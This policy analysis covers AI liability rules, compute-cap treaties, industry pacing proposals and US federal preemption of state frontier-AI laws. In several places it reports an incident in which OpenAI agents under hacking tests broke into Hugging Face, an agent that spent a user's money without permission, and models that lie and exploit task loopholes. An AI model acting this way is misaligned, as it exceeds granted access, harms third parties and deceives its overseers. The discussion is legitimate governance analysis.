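However, companies might respond by preventing only the small accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. A developer could avoid such claims by adding a confirmation step to purchases, and still do nothing about biological weapons. Weil concedes that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without much reducing catastrophic risk. He would therefore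 allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The unauthorised purchase would probably not meet that test, but the Hugging Face break-in might, because better isolation of agents during testing guards against both small and large escapes.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law, the law of civil claims for harm, should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers creating risks for other people. Liability also doesn't require officials to know which safeguards work. This is the usual argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks, and it applies at least as well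 to liability. But Weil's approach leaves the hard judgment to a judge or jury, who would know less about frontier models than a specialised regulator.

### Europe keeps the rule on defective products

The European Commission proposed two directives on liability in September 2022, one of which, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Code of Practice did not appear until July, so the Commission cannot have withdrawn the directive because a finished code had replaced it.

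The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows it is likely.

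The directive is much narrower than Weil's proposal. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data that they use exclusively for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive against OpenAI. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business. Some countries also let a developer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it is not enough to show that the developer missed it. Frontier developers might rely on this defence more than other manufacturers because they often do not know what their models can do.

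### The American bills

Senator Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, with Josh Hawley as a cosponsor. The bill would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a claim could be based on defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. The federal government, the states and private victims could sue.

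The bill's claims over design and warnings depend on whether the developer used reasonable care, while its claim over an unreasonably dangerous product comes closest to strict liability. According to PolicyRisk, a developer would have some protection from strict liability if the company deploying its system had made a major unauthorised change. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that stronger state laws could remain in force if they fit the bill's principles. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026 would also allow strict liability claims.

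The Hugging Face break-in made strict liability a more urgent question because it exposed a gap in the law on hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim who lost at least $5,000 sue, but generally only if the access was intentional. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

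Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI developers should pay for harm from faulty products as other manufacturers do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for strict liability. But the bill he announced the next day with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would base liability on fault. Under this bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage.

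If that law had applied in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents might hack, since it was testing them for hacking. The case would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, published a draft of her own CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Crowell & Moring groups the CLAIM Act with Hawley and Murphy's bill as a proposal to make developers and operators liable for hacking. Such a new right to sue could be based on fault or on strict liability.

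California's AB 316 stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously (Scarcella and Merken, 2026). The developer can still dispute causation or blame someone else. Fortune (2026) reports that Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

Companies are trying to use contracts to shift the cost of harm to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a leading AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can decide which of the two companies ultimately pays, but it does not bind a third party whom the AI agent harms. The AI LEAD Act has a separate part on unconscionable limits to liability.

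### A safety framework as evidence

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives victims a right to sue for a breach of its duties. Gluck found that the RAISE Act, as amended by agreement in December 2025, expressly rules out such a right, while SB 53 has no provision for one. A victim therefore needs another basis for a lawsuit, but can still use the developer's safety framework to support it. The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

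In a negligence case, a framework can show that the developer foresaw a danger and considered a particular safeguard feasible. A developer that had promised to isolate agents during hacking tests and then left them with internet access would struggle to argue that isolation was unreasonable. American courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what proper care requires, but not as conclusive proof.

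In California, a developer that breaks its own safety framework might be presumed negligent. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large frontier developer to break its own framework, so the victim of a catastrophe could try to invoke this presumption if the developer had skipped a promised test. A court might refuse to let a company's own document define the standard of care, and the developer could still show that it acted reasonably. But if the victim's argument succeeded, breaking a framework could cost the developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

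The AI LEAD Act would connect the two kinds of law more directly because, according to PolicyRisk, it treats a violation of a safety law as a defect. If that included SB 53, a model could be legally defective because its developer failed to follow its own safety framework. Europe's new directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, though it is uncertain whether a developer's duties under Article 55 would count as such requirements.

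Following a framework does not prove that a developer was careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer with a weak framework could lose a negligence case even if its competitors' frameworks were just as weak.

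A framework can also support a claim that the company misled people. Such a claim is strongest when made by customers who relied on the framework's promises, or by officials enforcing consumer protection law. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, is using that kind of law in a suit against OpenAI. Hugging Face bought nothing from OpenAI in reliance on its framework, so it would find such a claim harder to make.

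Lawsuits can make up for some of SB 53's weaknesses. Claimants can demand internal documents, including unredacted frameworks, although a judge may restrict who sees them. But the threat of a lawsuit gives developers another reason to write vague promises.

### Publishing in exchange for immunity

Some bills would limit the liability of developers that publish safety documents. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and PPC Land reports that it was in committee that spring.

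| Rule | Developer was careful | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, as Weil proposes | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Product liability | Pays if there was a defect | Pays if there was a defect | Pays if there was a defect |
| Negligence | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| SB 3444, for critical harms, if the developer published its reports | Does not pay | Does not pay | Loses the shield, so ordinary law applies |

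OpenAI said that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology. A liability shield would encourage companies to publish. The company in Weil's example has an expected liability of $20 million, so immunity would be worth far more to it than avoiding a $1 million penalty under SB 53. But after publishing, it would have much less financial reason to take ordinary care to prevent the catastrophe. Weil told Fortune that companies would get "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement.

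Other proposals attach more conditions. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage, but the enacted law does not. PYMNTS reports that a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give immunity to developers that publish a model card and key design specifications, but only where licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Unlike the bystanders whom SB 3444 would affect, a doctor can at least read the specifications and decide whether to rely on the model.

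Gluck confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a shield of this kind, and the publish-and-follow duty has so far changed liability little. Hawley, Murphy and Trahan proposed new liability rules a year after SB 53 became law, in response to an incident that its reporting rules did not cover. Their bills require fault or a defect, which is a poor sign for Weil's proposal, but safety frameworks had little to do with that choice. Krishnan notes that Hawley was already at odds with much of his party and the White House over liability. A rule that makes careful companies pay would be even harder to pass.

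## Limits on training compute

Under the compute thresholds in current law, a developer that meets its duties may train a model of any size. A compute cap would forbid training runs above a certain size, however careful the developer is.

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) could wipe out humanity. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. This limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and about a twentieth of the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

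| Operations in the training run | US state laws | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 | No duties | No duties | Allowed |
| 5 × 10^23 | No duties | No duties | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 5 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | Forbidden |
| 5 × 10^25 | No duties | Duties apply | Forbidden |
| 5 × 10^26 | Duties apply | Duties apply | Forbidden |

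Unless it won a special exemption, nobody could train a new model large enough to fall under the state laws.

### How the treaty would work

A developer would need permission before starting a training run in the middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which amounts to licensing training instead of release. Its government would give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the computing power and access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site, and either side could refuse. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

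By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap. Governments can't recall a model that anyone can download, so the treaty would instead limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need almost two years to perform 10^24. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in a week, so the treaty counts chips networked for a joint task as a single cluster.

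Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through supply-chain records, electricity use and whistleblowers. At declared sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, because nobody has yet built reliable tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

The United States and China would initially run the treaty's executive council, each with a veto. They could also check on each other with satellites and spies. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. A government caught working towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, other members could act to disrupt the work.

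Scher and colleagues point to arms control as a precedent. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They concede that the political will for their own treaty does not exist, and propose working toward that treaty in stages.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

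Neither the summary nor the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions a compute limit. The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One test is whether it matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might already describe some models on sale. The other is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

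Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance. Under a ban based on capabilities alone, a company might learn that it had broken the law only after training the dangerous model. The bill's drafters could avoid this by using a compute figure to define "advanced AI development", which would turn the pause into a temporary cap.

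Sanders had come closer to regulating compute in March, when he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. This would limit the total supply of computing power, but a company could still use all its existing chips to train one very large model.

### Calls for a slower pace from inside the industry

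The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

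Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He pointed out that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

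He proposed three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second step needs the government's help because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

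On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If a model could design its successor in 30 days, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. The proposal would limit the speed of development but not the compute used, since companies could still make each generation as large as they liked. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself and has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

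OpenAI's proposals also use measures other than compute. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity would reflect some gains from better algorithms that a count of operations misses, but it would reveal little about abilities a model acquires in later training.

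The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce the pause is to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models.

### Whether to build it at all

Amodei writes that the question has always been how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Supporters of a cap on training compute think companies and regulators are trying to settle how to build it before anyone knows the answer. A safety framework governs how a company builds a dangerous system, and SB 53 lets the company build the system as long as it follows the framework.

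Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to give a model reliable goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, and current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A superintelligent model with the wrong goals might leave no chance to correct the mistake. They think licensing would not help, because regulators don't know how to make such a model safe either. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

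The argument for a compute cap is strongest where it relies on the limits of testing. A cap does not require anyone to decide whether a risk is "acceptable", a judgment that safety frameworks leave to companies. It also applies before internal tests begin, when release rules do not yet apply.

But the argument depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The survey does not show that these respondents favour a cap. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that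 every country joined.

### Algorithms that need less compute

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. Soon after that, training one would be legal under a cap of 10^24. After about eight and a half years, a developer could train one without asking permission.

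The treaty's technical body could lower the cap, though either the United States or China could veto the change after 30 days. To keep the same margin of safety, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after a year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

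Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into better algorithms for general AI. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the 10^26 model would take more than eleven years to become legal instead of about four. The ban would be much harder to verify than a cap, because a researcher can work on an idea without a data centre. They hope to verify compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, since they think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A single breakthrough could still upset the plan. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

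Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. Caputo (2025) explains that large initial runs were relatively easy to regulate because they needed scarce chips and energy, and their size roughly predicted the model's abilities. The treaty also counts later training towards the cap, but a company can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools, and these methods don't count because they don't change the model.

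This gap has grown more serious since Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty in November 2025. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them, with more invasive monitoring. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the treaty may already need the additional controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

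### Rival states and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A deal between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. They therefore consider a cap in one country inadequate.

The New Indian Express doubts that governments could verify an agreement. It notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, but left out underground ones, which they couldn't. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. This objection is stronger against Amodei's speed limit than against the draft treaty, which would put inspectors inside data centres. But the treaty would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors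 to some of their most valuable facilities.

Neither government seems close to that. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's first essay with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires far less trust. The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a country that is behind stops racing if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but having fewer chips does not make it stop. This favours sharing evidence of danger with China, which Amodei's essay covers much more briefly than chip controls.

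A long halt would also delay any benefits of stronger models. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing models in use and allowing exceptions for fields such as medicine. Those exceptions would preserve most of the medical benefit only if specialised models could find the cures. If that took a general model able to do research in many fields, patients might wait decades.

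Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slower pace to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation of this kind would burden newcomers most. A cap could have the same effect even if no company had asked for it. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models trained before the cap, while no newcomer could legally train one as large.

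### Support for caps, before and after SB 53

No cap on training compute was close to becoming law, so framework laws did not displace one. In March 2023 hundreds of experts and entrepreneurs called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, as reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered draft text for a treaty. Even SB 1047, California's most demanding bill, would have let developers train models of any size if they met its conditions.

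Support for slowing down has grown since SB 53 passed. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the industry's letter and the Sanders–Casar bill followed in 2026. Faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face explain this growth better than any framework law does. But Sanders did use companies' voluntary frameworks to argue for the bill. In his press release, he quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to back them up, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

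A government that wanted to cap training runs at 10^27 operations could build on the existing laws, but they would help only a little with enforcement. They have made developers count the operations in their training runs, and the American laws include later fine-tuning in the total. Developers in Europe must also notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 operations, or when they know that it will.

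The treaty's cap of 10^24 operations would apply to many models that the laws do not cover. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the cap, without triggering the state laws or Article 55. SB 53 also requires its public report when a developer releases a model, after a training run that broke the cap would have ended. The state and EU systems both rely on developers to count operations honestly, while the treaty would check their figures against the chips.

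SB 1047 would have given California a small part of that verification by requiring identity checks on customers who rented computing power, but SB 53 left out this requirement.

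## The federal bills and the preemption of state law

Illinois could add outside audits to California's template because no federal law prevented it. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a "ceiling" stops states from requiring more than federal law does.

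If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law as a minimum standard, developers across the country would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and Illinois could keep its audits. If the law also barred states from requiring more, it would end the Illinois audits and prevent other states from requiring them. Congress could still add audits or licences itself, but it has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

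### The White House against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump kept pressing for preemption, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes that November (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

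Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The order did not repeal any state law, and the task force still has to win in court. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to repeal state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law either.

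Legal pressure can weaken a state law even without a court judgment. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, though other pressures may have contributed to that decision.

The administration has also opposed a state bill built around safety frameworks. HB 286, proposed by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have protected whistleblowers and required child protection plans for some chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared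 a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. It is unclear from these quotes which part the White House disliked most, but HB 286 resembled SB 53 closely enough to suggest that the administration's "minimally burdensome" standard might not include even a framework duty.

Industry groups mainly object to the cost of having many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of very large companies.

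### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks on much the same subjects as SB 53. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

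Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement of the new rules so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026). Illinois, for example, could have sued a developer for breaking the federal rules, but its legislature could not have added to them.

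Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year bar, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. Fiefia, who was one of them, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Illinois audit law was signed only nine months after SB 53.

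### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills and put its safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill gives large frontier developers the same duty to publish and follow a framework as California's SB 53, but it also goes well beyond that law.

The bill would apply to start-ups that spend heavily on AI development but earn little. It would define a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore need a framework, which the state laws do not require it to have.

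A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that frameworks would have to meet these requirements, but the section of the bill that creates the framework duty doesn't mention them. The sponsors would need to fix this, because a developer could otherwise argue that the requirements do not bind it.

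Every large developer would also need a yearly outside audit of whether it followed its framework, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. These organisations, which the June draft had already relied on, would report to the company and the government at least every six months, and the government could order extra assessments after an incident.

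The bill also defines "adequate", which the state laws do not. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would find that risk unacceptable. The verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and a small change in the estimated probability of damage could reverse the result.

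A developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to respond to a verifier's recommendations. The bill penalises developers for failing to send this response, but its list of violations does not include refusing to make the recommended changes. If a developer refused, the verifier would issue an unfavourable opinion, which the government would see. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

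The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend a model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could face ten years in prison.

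This power would cover models still being tested, which the proposals for government review before release leave out. To use it, however, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might not have met that standard.

Developers would probably have had to report the break-in, though. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a model and the theft of model weights are both critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report them. California's drafters had narrowed both categories in 2025.

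### What it would close to the states

In return, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside checks and incident reporting. The ban would have no end date. The sponsors have narrowed it since June, when it covered model development in general, and the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Capitol Releases.

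The word "new" is unclear. It might protect laws that states had already passed, but the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If a court followed the summary, all three would lose most of their force.

ARI objects that the bar would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework duty from that day, on the sponsors' reading, but developers would not need a federal framework or compliance audit until 1 January 2028. If the government licensed the first verifier on that later date, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. Capitol Releases reports that some groups that welcomed the bill wanted it to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would close the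 gap while keeping a single national standard.

The bar would affect the four alternatives differently. States could not require audits of catastrophic risk. They could not introduce licensing either, because the clause on outside checks covers any certification or "other approval" that a developer needs before training or releasing a model. Ordinary negligence and product liability law would survive, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. It is less clear whether a state could make only AI developers strictly liable, because the bill neither lists liability among the three areas nor expressly protects such a law.

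Neither a state limit on training compute nor a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, would clearly fall within the three areas. Read literally, the bill would prevent a state from requiring a report on a model but might let it forbid the model. Courts could avoid this odd result by finding that such a ban conflicts with the federal system, but states would have to pass the law and defend it to learn how courts would rule.

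### Trahan's November outline

On 19 November, two weeks after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would replace the bar on state laws with a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law, but weaker ones would be preempted. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

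To see the difference, suppose a state that wants to go further than Illinois passes a law in 2027 requiring every large frontier developer to hire a state-approved auditor, who must judge each year whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The table assumes that the federal bill had already become law at the start of that year.

| Federal law | Could the state require these audits? |
|---|---|
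| None | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Not until 2030, and later only if Congress did not renew the bar |
| FRONTIER Act, July | No, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November | Yes, if the state rule is more protective than the federal one |

Even under the outline, the state might have to defend its law in court. Its audit would cover more companies than the federal assessment but happen once a year instead of twice. One judge might compare the rules one by one, uphold the wider coverage and ignore the difference in timing, while another might ask whether the state's audit system is more protective overall. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by stating that developers must obey both laws unless doing so is impossible.

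A floor would also leave companies facing different rules in different states, which the industry wants to end. Matt Schruers, the chief executive of CCIA, argues that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a weak objection to the frontier laws because their heaviest duties apply only to large developers. His point that states might define the same terms differently is stronger, but Congress could standardise definitions without barring states from setting stricter rules.

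### Three other proposals

The Senate's majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan reports that in September the draft would have required AI companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty of care would restore something like the test in SB 1047. The government could also block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but outsiders could not tell how many because the senators had not published the text. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

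Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess them regularly, and developers could pay the evaluators directly, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The department could not stop a model on its own, even if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it. The draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

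*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now and might forestall stronger laws later. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to convince a judge before they could act. Judges can rule within hours, but officials might not have enough evidence to persuade one.

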